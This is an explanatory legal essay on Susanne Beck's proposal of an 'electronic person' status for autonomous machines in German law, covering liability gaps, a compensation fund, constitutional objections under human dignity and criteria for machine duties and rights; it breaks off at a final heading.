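# Susanne Beck's proposal of an "electronic person" in German law and its reception

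## What legal problem was the electronic person meant to solve?

The electronic person (German *elektronische Person*, or e-Person) is a proposed legal status for machines that make some decisions themselves. It would be a third kind of person in German law, alongside human beings and organisations such as companies. It would have its own assets, from which people harmed by the machine could claim compensation. Susanne Beck, a criminal lawyer and legal philosopher in Hannover, has written about the idea and the problem behind it since 2009.

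Beck was born in 1977, studied law in Würzburg and at the London School of Economics, and completed a doctorate on stem cell research and criminal law in 2006, according to ZKM's short biography *Susanne Beck*. KrimDok's library record *Beck, Susanne 1977-* shows that she worked as a researcher in Würzburg from 2008 to 2012 and has held her Hannover chair since 2013, the year of her habilitation (the German qualification for a professorship).

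Her texts on the subject differ in aim and in confidence, so their dates matter. The main ones are:

- 2009: an article on basic questions of robotics and law in the journal *Juristische Rundschau*
- 2010: Beck's *Brauchen wir ein Roboterrecht?* ("Do we need a robot law?"), a paper for a conference on human-robot interaction in Berlin that December
- 2012: two English texts on electronic personhood with Würzburg colleagues, both in the publication lists of the Forschungsstelle KI- und RobotRecht, the university's research centre on robot law
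- 2014 to 2016: a chapter and two articles in English on the diffusion of responsibility, meaning its spread over so many people and machines that nobody can show who was at fault
- 2017: an article in the Swiss journal *Aktuelle Juristische Praxis*
- 2020: Beck's *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme*, on diffusion in criminal law
- 2023: Beck's *Diffusion individueller rechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit beim Einsatz lernender Systeme*, in a criminology journal

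### Persons, things and animals

German private law recognises two kinds of person. Natural persons are human beings, from birth. Juristic persons are organisations, such as a limited company (GmbH) or a registered association, that can hold rights and duties in their own name. Holding rights means being able to own a house, be owed money or bring a claim. Someone with duties can owe things to others, so a court can give judgment against them and creditors can seize their assets. Lawyers call anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties a legal subject (*Rechtssubjekt*).

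In law, a machine is a thing. Wendehorst (2020) explains that rules about machines are addressed to the people who make or operate them. She adds that even a rule addressed to a GmbH is ultimately directed at human beings, since only they can act for the company.

Animals fit badly into this scheme. Since 1990 the Civil Code has stated that they are not things, but it applies the rules on things to them unless a special provision says otherwise. Article 20a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, obliges the state to protect animals, but they still cannot own property or owe obligations. For Beck, animals, embryos and companies all show that an entity may have legal status in one area of law and not in another.

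A robot is legally a thing, so it cannot owe damages. Anyone it injures must find a person who is liable for the harm, and according to Beck, they will often fail to find one.

### A fault that nobody can trace

In her 2010 paper, Beck argues that lawyers should apply existing law to robots and that the legislature should add to it where it falls short. She does not want a wholly new code. By "robots" she means anything with artificial intelligence, including software agents, but not machines that merely execute commands.

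Beck writes that when a learning machine goes wrong, it is in many cases almost impossible to identify the defect that led to the error, because so many people have shaped the machine. Researchers supply the knowledge it is based on, and several manufacturers supply the parts. Programmers set a framework of data and decision procedures, but the framework changes once the machine starts to take in its surroundings and someone starts to train it. The user changes it further by rewarding some decisions and penalising others.

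Assistance systems such as parking aids complicate matters further because the user makes the final decision or can switch off the automatic control. Beck thinks such machines need a black box that records whether the human or the machine was steering, but this record would not settle who is liable. A system that users may not rely on is pointless, but if they may rely on it, the user of a dangerous machine can shed responsibility by switching on an aid that he knows may fail. Lawyers at the time disagreed about whether users should bear extensive liability.

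Beck then considers the existing routes to compensation. A buyer has a contract with the seller, and the Product Liability Act adds a claim against the manufacturer that does not depend on fault. Both suit a product that does not change after it leaves the factory, but a robot keeps developing as its user gives it information. Beck therefore thinks it inappropriate for the producer to bear the full burden of proving a product harmless. The Act makes an exception where the circumstances suggest that the producer is not responsible, but in her view deciding this case by case makes the law uncertain. She says one could also argue that anyone who buys such an unpredictable machine knowingly accepts some of the risk. She suggests a new category of contract for robots that takes account of the consumer's weaker position.

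Beck overstates the producer's burden here. Under section 1(4) of the Act the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and the producer has to prove only the grounds that would exclude liability. The correction helps her larger argument, since it is then the victim who first runs into the untraceable cause. (The European Union has since replaced the directive on which the Act rests.)

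A passer-by harmed by a robot has no contract to rely on and must often turn to general tort law, which normally requires proof that somebody acted intentionally or negligently. Beck considers borrowing from the liability of animal keepers. The owner of a pet dog is liable for a bite even if he did nothing wrong, and dogs, like robots, do things that nobody foresaw in detail. Unlike a dog, however, a robot has a manufacturer. A rule that made only the user liable could hide the share that researchers and producers had in the fault, and a further rule would be needed to divide liability among them all. Later work also makes the comparison, including Mayrhofer's book *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023), which compares liability for human, animal and technical agents.

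Insurance would not always avoid the question of who did what wrong. Someone would still have to decide when the insurer pays and when the people involved do, and insurance law often draws that line between simple and gross negligence. Cover was also hard to arrange in 2010, when researchers in Würzburg who had built a robotic wheelchair for elderly people had to insure it as a moped because no suitable category existed. Beck also doubts that insurers will take on risks they can neither predict nor control. She mentions a public register, modelled on the commercial register, where others could look up a robot's insurance cover, abilities and degree of autonomy. Gless, Silverman and Weigend report a similar range of options among private lawyers, including a compensation fund and liability of the machine itself.

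Criminal courts have no fund or insurer to fall back on. To convict someone of negligent killing or negligent bodily harm, a court must establish beyond doubt which duty of care the accused had, that he breached it, and that this breach led to this injury. Beck expects courts to succeed in this only rarely where robots are involved. She is most troubled by this result in the case of armed guard robots, whose users could leave the "decision" to shoot to the machine. She considers treating these users like people who install a spring gun, who lawyers assume decide to wound or kill when they set it up. But a robot has far more room for decision than a spring gun, and it may shoot because of a programming error or false information picked up later, so she does not simply hold the user responsible.

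### The white lorry

Ten years later Beck worked through the criminal side with an invented accident. Manufacturer H builds self-driving cars, and P is one of its programmers. The licensing authority inspects a car that P has programmed, the keeper X takes delivery, and A drives it as a taxi. On one trip A trusts the car and watches a film. A white lorry is standing across the road. The sun is shining on its tarpaulin and the sensors do not react, a possibility that had not occurred to P. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and severely injures B, a pedestrian on the pavement. (The facts recall a crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white trailer and its driver died. In Beck's version the victim is a bystander.)

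Beck does not decide whether A, P or H is criminally liable. She examines the general conditions of criminal liability and uses the case to show what happens to them.

A prosecutor needs a human act to start from. Beck considers punishing the machine politically unimaginable for the foreseeable future, which leaves the researcher, programmer, manufacturer, seller and user as possible defendants. Prosecutors often settle on one of them because the proof is easier or the public effect greater, and she wants that choice scrutinised. Behaviour also counts as an act only if the person's will controls it or could control it. Someone asleep in a car that has taken over all driving functions is not driving, so he can be liable only for an omission, and only if he had a duty to intervene. A was awake, but the natural charge against him is still that he failed to watch the road.

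Even if a person had a duty to watch the machine, German courts and scholars must still be able to regard the injury as his work, a requirement that the prevailing doctrine calls objective attribution (*objektive Zurechnung*). For Beck, the new difficulty is the machine's part in the decision, since ordinary factory products already raise the problem of many people being involved. The machine's programming, training and data become so entangled with the human contribution that the outcome can hardly be called the human's own work, and she asks whether this alone prevents attribution.

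Many lawyers and engineers want to keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves or supervises what the machine does, and some conclude that this person is responsible for the result. Beck rejects that as a default. People use such systems to make up for their own slowness and lack of information. If society accepts this use, perhaps because the machine makes fewer mistakes, Beck finds it unconvincing to hold the user criminally responsible for every wrong decision. Users would then have to check everything, and the system would no longer relieve them of work. A driver would have to concentrate all the time, which is harder after a long stretch of doing nothing. Beck cites estimates that people who merely monitor a car need between 6 and 26 seconds to take over. Her other example is Facebook's moderators, who have three seconds to judge a post and see none of its context.

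Beck would accept the lost usefulness if the human deserved the blame. She thinks the human usually does not, because the result is mainly the machine's work and the human has little meaningful control. As a rule of thumb, she proposes that the harder it is, psychologically and physically, to decide against the machine, the more readily a court should deny attribution to the human. Where real control remains, the human stays responsible. In English slides from two years earlier, Beck (2018) also calls transferring existing concepts to the human in the loop the wrong solution "for many cases".

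The argument is persuasive for the moderator but weaker for the taxi driver, who made it harder for himself to step in when he started the film. It also depends on what society has actually accepted. Since 2017, section 1b of the Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers of highly automated cars to turn their attention from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts them to or when obvious circumstances require it. If the lorry was obvious to anyone who glanced up, a court could convict A.

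The difficulty for the programmer is foreseeability. Everyone at H knows that self-driving cars will some day injure somebody, but nobody can foresee the particular accident in detail, and this becomes harder as the system becomes more autonomous. If general knowledge is enough for negligence, everyone who builds or uses such a car risks prosecution, and Beck fears that they would stop. If the law requires foresight of the particular course of events, P probably goes free, since sunlight on a tarpaulin had not occurred to him (though a court would also ask whether it should have). Beck does not choose between the two standards, and recommends only that courts consider how likely, how large and how specific the harm was. Schiemann (2026), reviewing a recent book on criminal law and machines, reports that attribution often reaches its limits because concrete foreseeability is required, and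 that the principle of guilt weighs against criminal liability without fault.

Negligence also requires a breach of the duty of care. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the accused's line of work would have done, and they use technical norms to help answer this. In 2020 there were few such norms for learning systems. Beck argues that companies' internal guidelines are a poor substitute because they mostly protect the company, and criminal law should enforce only rules that society at large accepts. Society has also not settled how much risk it will allow. People who choose to use a system can accept its dangers, but B was walking on the pavement and had accepted none, so the permitted risk must be lower for people like him. Beck wants an open public debate to settle how much lower, taking into account who benefits from the system, how well those involved can control it and whether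 they have done everything possible to reduce the danger.

Beck concludes that courts in this field can rarely attribute a blameworthy act to one responsible individual. She does not welcome this, because people may lose confidence in a norm if a serious injury has no consequences, and money may not fully make good what happened to the victim. A conviction also shows the public that a rule holds, more forcefully than damages or better regulation can. But she ties individual responsibility to human dignity under Article 1(1) of the Basic Law and does not want criminal law to give it up for the sake of results. The legislator might attach liability to creating dangerous situations or to positions of power, but that would mean rebuilding criminal responsibility, and she is unsure that it can be done. She ends the article by saying that there is no single right answer. Reducing criminal liability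 is only a first step, because it does not meet the need to hold someone responsible, guard against dangerous technology and compensate the injured.

The 2020 article mentions insurance and "collective" addressees of liability, both of which it assigns to private law, but it does not propose an electronic person. Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?*, a magazine report on Beck's work, connects the idea more clearly to compensation. She accepts that a society that decides to use robots must live with the possibility that something goes wrong, but she thinks the people injured should still receive something. She and others have therefore discussed giving the machine a legal status, perhaps with money that its makers, owners and operators pay in beforehand.

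## What did Beck propose, and why a new status?

Beck, in *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen* ("Sense and nonsense of questions about status"), a lecture on the legal and moral standing of robots and other entities, sketched what an electronic person could look like. Her slides carry no date, but they give her affiliation as Gießen and Würzburg, so she probably gave the lecture before she took up her Hannover chair in 2013. A book chapter of the same year grew out of it. On the slides, the design has six parts:

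- The programmer, manufacturer, seller and user pay into a liability fund (*Haftungsmasse*), and the machine may earn a "wage" as well.
- The e-Person takes part in legal dealings independently.
- It is liable itself for what it does there.
- To the same extent, it has rights of its own.
- Where someone can prove that a participant made an error, recourse against that participant (*Durchgriff*) remains possible.
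- A public register, comparable to the commercial register, contains specific information about the machine.

The e-Person would therefore have partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), meaning it could hold only the rights and duties its purpose requires. A delivery robot with this status might own its fund, order a spare part and owe damages for a broken fence, but it could not vote or marry.

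Beck does not list the rights on her slides. In her 2010 Berlin paper, which appeared in the conference volume by Shimizu, Wagner and colleagues, she argues that there must be some, because it is implausible to hold a robot legally responsible for its conduct yet deny it any procedural rights. Someone would have to exercise those rights for the machine, as a managing director does for a GmbH, but Beck does not say who.

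The word *Durchgriff* comes from company law. Shareholders of a GmbH normally lose only what they have invested, and courts let creditors reach through the company to the shareholders' own money only in exceptional cases. Beck instead requires a provable error, so a programmer shown to have been negligent could still be held personally liable. But the fund exists because such proof often fails, so recourse will help least in the cases she designed the fund for.

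The register would let others find out what they are dealing with. In the 2010 paper, Beck imagines each robot carrying a personal signature that the other party can read electronically to learn, among other things, the limit of the robot's liability. A business partner, human or machine, could then decide whether to trust the robot with a large contract. The register would be less useful to a pedestrian hit by a robot, who would have no chance to look it up beforehand.

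### Two accidents and one fund

Beck gives no amounts, so the following case is invented. A delivery robot has the status of an e-Person. Its programmer, manufacturer, seller and user have each paid in 50,000 euros, for a total of 200,000. The robot injures a cyclist and, some months later, a pedestrian, and nobody can find out why it went wrong either time.

| Victim | Damage | Fund pays | Left in the fund | Not covered |
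|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 120,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 150,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 70,000 |

The cyclist is paid in full, but the pedestrian receives 70,000 euros too little. Each of the four participants has lost 50,000 euros, whatever part they played in the accidents, though the manufacturer and seller may well have passed their share on to the user in the price.

If an expert proves that a programming error caused the second accident, the pedestrian can claim the missing 70,000 from the programmer. If the error caused the first accident instead, the outcome depends on whether only the victim may take recourse or the e-Person may do so too, which Beck leaves open. The cyclist has already received his money and has no reason to sue. If the e-Person can recover the 120,000 from the programmer, its fund is back at 200,000 before the second accident, the pedestrian receives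 the full 150,000, and 50,000 remains.

Beck also proposes no rule for an empty fund. The legislature could require the participants to top it up, or take the robot off the road until they do. It could also treat the e-Person like an insolvent company. If both claims were still open then, the cyclist and the pedestrian would share the 200,000 euros in proportion to their losses, receiving about 88,900 and 111,100 euros. The total shortfall would still be 70,000 euros, but each of them would bear part of it. These losses are modest compared with the minimum personal injury cover that German law requires of car owners, which is 7.5 million euros.

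The example assumes that the e-Person pays for any harm it causes, but Beck writes only that it is liable. If it had to pay only for its mistakes, a court would need a standard for what counts as a machine's mistake, and the victim would again have to prove what went wrong inside it.

### What questions of status are good for

Beck opens the lecture with a passage from the philosopher John Sullins, who holds that a robot is a moral agent once we can reasonably describe it as having its own intentions and responsibilities. She leaves open whether he is right and asks first whether it makes sense to ask about a robot's status at all, and then which status it might have.

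Beck's question presupposes that people ascribe status to things. If some beings have a status whatever anyone decides, no one can choose it for them. Beck assumes for the lecture that status is always ascribed. She adds that someone who rejects this assumption can still ask when it is useful to raise the matter.

Beck thinks the concept of a status is often useful. People who ask about the moral status of an embryo in a test tube, for example, want to know how far it deserves protection and how they may treat it. A status combines many arguments about such questions into one and isolates the characteristics that matter. It also lets lawyers apply existing rules. Once an association counts as a juristic person, all the rules for such persons apply to it without a separate debate on each. Lawmakers can look at what similar statuses led to in the past, and people may follow rules more readily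 if the status reinforces what they already feel is right.

The same shortcut can mislead, because people who argue by comparison tend to look only at the similarities or only at the differences, and may force an entity into categories that do not fit it. Rules made for something else then leave gaps. Reusing old categories also strengthens them, even when they were due for revision.

Beck thinks robots are a particularly difficult case because human categories such as action, autonomy, suffering and dignity do not easily apply to them, and science fiction has distorted what people expect of them. Arguments from nature or religion, which feature heavily in the debate about embryos, are also hard to apply to machines.

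In her 2010 paper, Beck illustrates the difficulty with the question of whether a robot could have a duty. Kant defined duty as the necessity of acting out of respect for the law, and Beck takes from him that a duty needs some effect inside the one who has it. A dog that avoids something because it remembers the punishment has no duty to avoid it. Similarly, a robot that merely weighs advantages, disadvantages and norms is a "decision automaton", which can work well or badly but cannot breach a duty. To have a duty, the robot would have to understand itself as bound, and the rest of society would have to regard it as bound too.

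No test can prove such an inner state. Beck asks whether it would be evidence if a robot one day said that it was aware of itself and responded to reasons. In 2010 she proposed using the best tests available and, where they give plausible signs of the characteristic, assuming in case of doubt that it is present, especially when rights are at stake. That approach may be adequate for a debate about protecting robots, but it is a poor basis for compensation, since an injured cyclist's claim should not depend on whether the robot that hit him has a sense of obligation.

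### Two ways to do without a status

In the lecture Beck considers two alternatives. The legislature could write separate rules for each problem, such as self-driving cars or surgical robots, without ever deciding what a robot is. Such rules can be precise and fit each machine's peculiarities. But this approach is complex, because it requires many separate debates and provides no consistent concept to connect the results. Beck recommended something similar in Berlin, where she wanted to keep existing law and add to it where necessary.

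Lawyers could also drop the division between humans and machines and derive legal consequences from the structure of what happened, whoever or whatever did it. The law would then respond to real events, in which people and machines often decide together, rather than to an ideal picture of human action. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, whom Beck cites in the 2010 paper, goes in this direction with his "hybrids", associations of human and non-human participants. Beck worries that this would soften central concepts of law and morality. If "action" covers whatever a car does, the word may no longer pick out what makes a human act blameworthy.

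Beck's compromise is a posited status (*Setzung*), which the legislator creates by decision rather than deriving it from the nature of the machine. The e-Person is her example of how this could look in law. It would borrow human concepts such as action, intelligence, autonomy and guilt only where that is unavoidable. Otherwise it would rest on concepts, such as liability and attribution, that are as neutral as possible and that the legislator defines for the purpose. The GmbH is a precedent of sorts, because the legislator created it by statute in 1892 without anyone having to prove that it had mental capacities.

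This removes the problem of the robot's inner life, because an e-Person would owe damages whether or not it could feel obliged to pay them. The proposal still relies on analogy, however. The fund, the register and the *Durchgriff* all resemble company law, although human beings decide for a company and the e-Person is meant for machines that partly decide for themselves. Beck gives good reasons why a status for machines, if there is to be one, should be laid down by law. Her case against separate rules is weaker, because she objects only to their complexity and lack of coherence, and a legislator might prefer to accept both.

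### Six roles for a robot

The e-Person is one of several positions that the law could give a machine. Beck lists six, each with a rough equivalent:

| Role | Equivalent | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Thing | The machine has no rights or duties, and only people can be liable |
| Messenger (*Bote*) | Legal entity | It delivers a decision that its user has made |
| Representative (*Stellvertreter*) | Legal entity | It makes the decision, and the contract binds its user |
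| Indirect holder of rights | Animal | The law protects it, but it owns and owes nothing |
| Holder of specific rights and duties | Juristic person | It can own, owe and sue within set limits |
| Holder of full rights and duties | Human being | It has the same legal position as a human being |

In 2010 German courts treated robots as tools, and only software that concludes contracts had prompted a debate about whether it was more than a tool. Some lawyers regarded such software as a messenger, others regarded it as a representative, and a third group compared its user to someone who signs a blank form and lets another person fill it in. The case law was no clearer. Beck reports that the Federal Court of Justice refused to let a party rescind a contract over its software's miscalculation, but allowed rescission when the software had made an error in transmission.

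None of the first four roles gives the machine any money, which matters even for contracts. Under section 179 of the Civil Code, a representative who acts without authority generally owes the other side performance or damages. Software that exceeds its instructions has nothing to pay with, whereas an e-Person would have its fund. Full equality with human beings would go much further than compensation requires, and Beck thinks the constitution forbids it. That leaves the company-like role, and the e-Person is a version of it. Her 2010 paper also mentions duties without rights and rights without duties, but the e-Person she designed would have both rights and duties.

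### From a footnote to a set of questions

Beck's support for the idea stayed tentative. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, cite her 2009 article from *Juristische Rundschau* on the lack of an agreed definition of artificial intelligence. They think an e-Person could fill gaps in the law on contracts and liability. Beck's early aims were modest. She and her colleagues wanted to point out legal problems and start a discussion, and Universität Würzburg quotes her as saying that the university's three-year robotics project would not end with a catalogue of laws that solved them all.

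The electronic person appears in a footnote in the 2010 paper. Beck writes that if the law should ever ascribe rights and duties to robots, it would be advisable to create a separate category for them, such as "electronic persons". She concludes in the main text that the legal system permits such a step but does not require it. She also sees a practical drawback, since a robot with rights might be harder to reprogram or switch off.

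The lecture is much more concrete, but even there Beck calls the e-Person a "possibility" and claims only that such a status can make discussion and regulation somewhat easier.

Beck's 2016 article on intelligent agents and criminal law has "electronic personhood" in its subtitle. According to Giannini's *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Beck argues there that researchers and manufacturers who comply with technical standards are usually convinced they are acting lawfully, and suggests that an unavoidable mistake about this could rule out negligence. Giannini reads her as wanting to restrict the use of criminal law in the development of technology. Such a restriction would make compensation more important for victims, but Giannini does not report Beck using this to argue for the e-Person.

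Two other texts are no more definite. In *Intelligent Agents and the Law*, undated slides for a talk in English, Beck describes a radiologist who chooses a wrong diagnosis because her software, fed with biased data, never suggested the right one. Under "Possible Solutions", Beck first lists people and bodies whose liability might need reassessment, from the programmer to the clinic and the insurers. She then raises five questions about electronic personhood, asking whether a legal status for machines is possible, whether it makes sense, and what its conditions, legal consequences and social consequences are. The slides contain no answers, and Beck's summary does not return to the subject. She may have answered the questions aloud, so the slides alone would be weak evidence that she had doubts.

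Beck is also cautious in her 2018 book chapter, *Robotics and Criminal Law*. She writes that a new legal actor "might be necessary" because negligence, product liability and strict liability are all difficult to apply to autonomous machines. When Horizons later reported on her work, it was still unclear what this legal actor would look like. She adds in the chapter that developers and manufacturers can prepare for possible financial liability through insurance or collective payments, neither of which would require the machine to become a legal person.

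## Does human dignity rule it out, and how far can legal subjectivity extend?

A German law creating an e-Person would have to comply with Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, which declares human dignity inviolable. A two-thirds majority can change most of the constitution, but Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the principles laid down in Article 1. If human dignity means that a thing can never hold rights or duties, parliament could not give a machine its own fund, even by amending the constitution.

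The constitutional lawyer Rupert Scholz reads the article in this way. Beck, in *Brauchen wir ein Roboterrecht?*, quotes his commentary on Article 20a, the provision on protecting nature and animals. According to Scholz, dignity preserves the human being's unmistakable standing as a subject, and with it an exclusive position as legal subject. Every constitutional guarantee therefore refers back to human beings. He concludes that the law cannot turn things, parts of nature or other objects in the physical world into legal subjects in any form. (Read literally, this covers a delivery robot but not a trading program, which has no body. He can hardly have meant to let the program through.)

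Beck grants that such a reading could end the debate about rights and duties for robots. Only indirect protection would remain. A statute could, for instance, forbid people to smash robots for fun, but a robot could not own anything, and a cyclist it ran over would have no claim against it.

Her answer takes up only a few lines. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The legislature, acting for society, can ascribe rights and duties to entities other than human beings, as companies and animals show.
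2. Legal status comes in several forms, so an entity can hold some rights and duties without holding all of them.
3. The Basic Law forbids only making other entities the full equals of human beings.
4. A machine with a few rights and duties is not the full equal of a human being.

Beck concludes that such a status does not necessarily breach the Basic Law. She is right to introduce the second step cautiously, with "if one assumes", because Scholz denies things any legal subjectivity, however limited. Beck shows that the e-Person is permissible on a different view of legal status, but she does not refute Scholz. The question is whether that view fits the constitution better than his.

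### Companies, foundations and animals

Beck's best evidence that legal subjects need not be human is that the Basic Law gives companies some basic rights. Article 19(3) extends basic rights to domestic juristic persons as far as the nature of each right allows, so a GmbH can rely on the protection of property but not on the protection of marriage.

Scholz could reply that a company is just human beings acting together. Forster and Rieder show that this reply has support in German law but doesn't cover every legal person. Article 9(1) protects the founding of associations partly because people develop their personalities in groups, and the Federal Constitutional Court justifies companies' basic rights by reference to the people behind them, their "personal substrate". But the court also grants basic rights to foundations, which have no members and consist mainly of assets.

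An e-Person would resemble a foundation in that its fund is money several people have set aside for a purpose. The comparison fits the machine less well, because a foundation has a human board that carries out the founder's wishes, whereas the e-Person is meant to take part in legal dealings independently. The legislature could require the e-Person to have a human manager. That would weaken the constitutional objection considerably, but the e-Person would then differ little from a foundation, apart from the robot.

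The example of animals supports Beck's proposal less, because Article 20a protects them in the indirect way that Scholz allows anyway. Forster and Rieder report a rival view that the article protects animals because they can suffer. Some supporters of this view infer that the legislature could make animals legal persons. Even if they are right, their argument rests on suffering, and nobody proposes a compensation fund for delivery robots on that ground.

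Beck gives no separate reason for the third step, the ban on full equality. The Constitutional Court usually tests for a breach of dignity with the "object formula", which forbids treating a human being as a mere object. Forster and Rieder describe a camp, represented by the public lawyer Jens Kersten, that takes Article 1 to give human beings no exclusive status. On this reading, even full equality for machines would not obviously breach dignity, so long as human beings kept their own standing. It is easy to give a reason for denying machines some rights. If every copy of a program had a vote, for example, whoever ran the most copies would win the election, though this concerns democracy at least as much as dignity.

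The object formula also bears on how machines affect people. Hochmann-Glattmann (2023), in *Autonome technische (Pflege-)Systeme und die Menschenwürde*, applies it to care robots and asks, among other things, whether they deceive patients, take decisions away from them or force them to adapt to the technology. A patient faces these dangers whether the law classifies the robot as a thing or an e-Person.

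Wendehorst (2020), in *KI und Rechtsnormen der Haftbarkeit*, rejects the e-Person and objects to treating machines like human beings, even in a few respects, merely because their algorithms optimise and rewrite themselves. This objection is only partly convincing against Beck's design, because companies also own assets and owe damages, so neither is peculiar to human beings.

Forster and Rieder side with Beck. They trace present law to Kant and Savigny, for whom a legal subject needs moral freedom or free will, and therefore class robots as legal objects. For future law, they argue that the Basic Law permits exceptions to its focus on human beings where social, legal or economic reasons require them, so recognising robots as legal subjects would not be unconstitutional in itself. They still want the boundary between human and machine to remain constitutive.

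If compulsory insurance would compensate victims equally well, it is hard to see what would "require" the exception, and the constitutional question would then depend on whether the e-Person is useful. Beck's version avoids this because under it the status only has to stay below full equality.

Recent dissertations have not returned to Scholz's position. Neuhöfer (2023), in *Grundrechtsfähigkeit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, treats dignity as a claim to inclusion that only human beings have, but still develops a partial capacity for basic rights for AI. To own a fund and pay damages, the e-Person needs only capacity in private law, which a statute can confer. Whether it could also invoke basic rights against the state is a separate question.

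Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, devotes a section to whether legal subjectivity for AI would breach Article 1(1). She also examines possible limits on such a status, including voting, the exercise of state power and the position of an employer. These limits would give some content to Beck's vague "full equality". Hawighorst concludes that the legislature constructs legal subjectivity within constitutional limits, and that a status for AI is feasible in theory but not necessary at present. Whether to create one is a political decision. Her conclusion that it is feasible implies that she does not think Article 1 rules it out. The book does not obviously draw on Beck on this point. Its introduction lists early supporters of a legal status for AI, but Beck appears there only as the editor of a volume.

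### What a duty demands of a machine

In 2010, Beck argued that constitutional permission was not enough, because a machine could have a duty only if it understood itself as bound. By this she means less an emotion than a certain self-perception and a grasp that norms govern the situation. Programming a robot to comply with the law does not meet this condition. Drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, she adds that a duty can require its bearer to put its own wishes aside.

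For a more exact test she turns to two German books. Matthias's *Automaten als Träger von Rechten und Pflichten* (2008) supplies five criteria:

- **Intentionality:** the actor's conduct is neither pure chance nor dictated by its surroundings. It can want, strive, fear and avoid, and it forms goals and plans accordingly.
- **Responsiveness to reasons:** it can change its conduct when it meets convincing reasons.
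- **Second-order desires:** it has wishes of its own and is free to choose them.
- **Sanity:** the wishes it chooses are comparable to those of similar actors in the same situation.
- **Intended and foreseeable consequences:** it can tell what it intends from what it merely foresees.

John's *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* (2007) gives a shorter list of criteria (self-consciousness, social competence and legal expediency) and does not require an actor to meet all three.

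The same machine can pass one list and fail the other. An ordinary delivery robot plans its route and brakes for a dog, but it did not choose its goal of delivering parcels, so it fails Matthias's test. It might pass John's on expediency alone, much as a GmbH does. Beck does not choose between the two lists. She thinks robots will quite likely satisfy criteria of this kind, and says that one could add to the lists, shorten them or rank their items.

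Beck treats expediency separately, because it concerns whether the legislature *should* impose duties on a machine. She sees a good deal in favour of doing so, since victims have such trouble finding someone liable that protecting their rights may itself require machines to have duties. A robot could meet its civil liability from wages or insurance, or by working off the damage. (Someone would still bear the cost, because a robot working off its debt is not earning money for its user.) For liability resembling criminal responsibility, she mentions sanctions or reprogramming. However, she holds that the law must not impose duties a robot cannot fulfil, so where machines differ from people, their duties must differ too.

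Almost all these criteria concern the robot itself, but Beck also requires social acceptance, because the law rests on people recognising each other as members of a legal community. In 2010 she saw no such acceptance, though she thought society might redraw its boundaries as machines developed.

Recognition is a plausible condition for joining a community of equals. It is too strict for a compensation fund, since a bank can lend to a GmbH without regarding it as a fellow member of a community. Recognition is also an unreliable guide to who can bear duties. Forster and Rieder recall that Roman law classed slaves as things, and nobody would now conclude that slaves were incapable of bearing duties.

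### Rights, equality and proof

At a minimum, Beck would give electronic persons the procedural rights that go with liability. The authorities would also need a way to communicate with a robot, for example to serve an administrative act, terminate a contract or bring a claim. If robots come to understand such messages and can act on them, she would have the messages addressed to the robots directly.

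Whether robots could hold rights beyond this minimum depends on what a right presupposes. According to Beck, the holder of a right must have goods that others can violate and must be able to perceive the violation. She expects future robots to perceive themselves and their place in the world at least rationally, so they might understand an insult or be affected by seeing themselves as second-class.

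Beck's requirement of perception cannot hold for rights in general. Under German law, a newborn can own a house without being able to notice a break-in, and a GmbH can own one without perceiving anything at all. The requirement makes more sense for rights that protect someone from being hurt or humiliated. The e-Person would mostly have other rights, such as the right to own its fund or defend it in court.

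Beck sees disadvantages in going further and giving robots rights, which would make them harder to reprogram or switch off. She also raises the argument, citing the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, that even trying to build such machines is problematic, because the first generation would probably have no rights and suffer discrimination.

Beck concludes that the constitution could be amended to give robots rights, but that it does not oblige the legislature to do so. Under Article 3(1), all human beings are equal before the law. She notes that this wording could be read to exclude robots, in which case applying the article to them directly would require an amendment. Alternatively, a new paragraph in Article 19 could extend basic rights to robots as far as those rights suit machines, on the model of juristic persons. Human beings made the legal order for human beings, which she sees as a reason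 to confine equality to them. But she also argues that treating like cases alike is part of the idea of law and cannot simply be reserved for one group. She finds it at least equally defensible to give certain rights to entities that resemble human beings in certain respects. Any amendment would still have to respect Article 1, so it could not be used to avoid Scholz's argument.

People developed all the criteria on these lists by observing other people, so applying them to machines yields only an approximation. Most of the criteria also concern inner traits, which no one can prove. We infer such traits in other human beings from our own experience, but that does not help with a robot.

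Beck's proposal to presume a trait in case of doubt, once plausible tests point to it, has two justifications. Treating a non-human entity as a person makes it easier to deal with, an idea she takes from the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner, and it avoids causing needless suffering to something that may be able to suffer. The second justification is a serious argument for rights but a weak one for duties, because presuming that a robot can feel bound does not spare it pain. Beck also suggests that the lack of proof may justify giving social acceptance more weight. That would make the decision easier, but a popular robot might then acquire rights that an equally capable but less likeable one did not.

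### Does a posited status avoid these tests?

In Beck's later lecture the status is posited, so the core of the design does not depend on the 2010 criteria. A court can order payment from a fund whatever goes on inside the machine. Positing the status also strengthens the constitutional argument. In 2010 Beck concluded that the law may ascribe rights and duties to robots in so far as they come to resemble human beings. This version is the most likely to alarm someone who reads Article 1 as Scholz does, because it justifies the status by that resemblance. A posited status implies no resemblance. It would still fall under Scholz's ban, since he rejects any personification of things, but an opponent could no longer say that the legislature had declared machines to be like people.

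The criteria become relevant again if the e-Person is to do more than pay. If it is to have rights for its own sake, and not merely to protect the fund, its capacity to suffer matters. Criminal punishment would again raise the question of guilt. Beck has set her earlier questions aside for these purposes without answering them, and because she still allows human concepts where they are unavoidable, all of those questions may return.

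Even the simple version has a drawback. By the 2010 standard, an e-Person that only pays has no duty, because nothing in it is bound. That leaves only a rule about whose money the victim receives, and one may ask why such a rule needs a legal person.

### Auer's reply to Teubner

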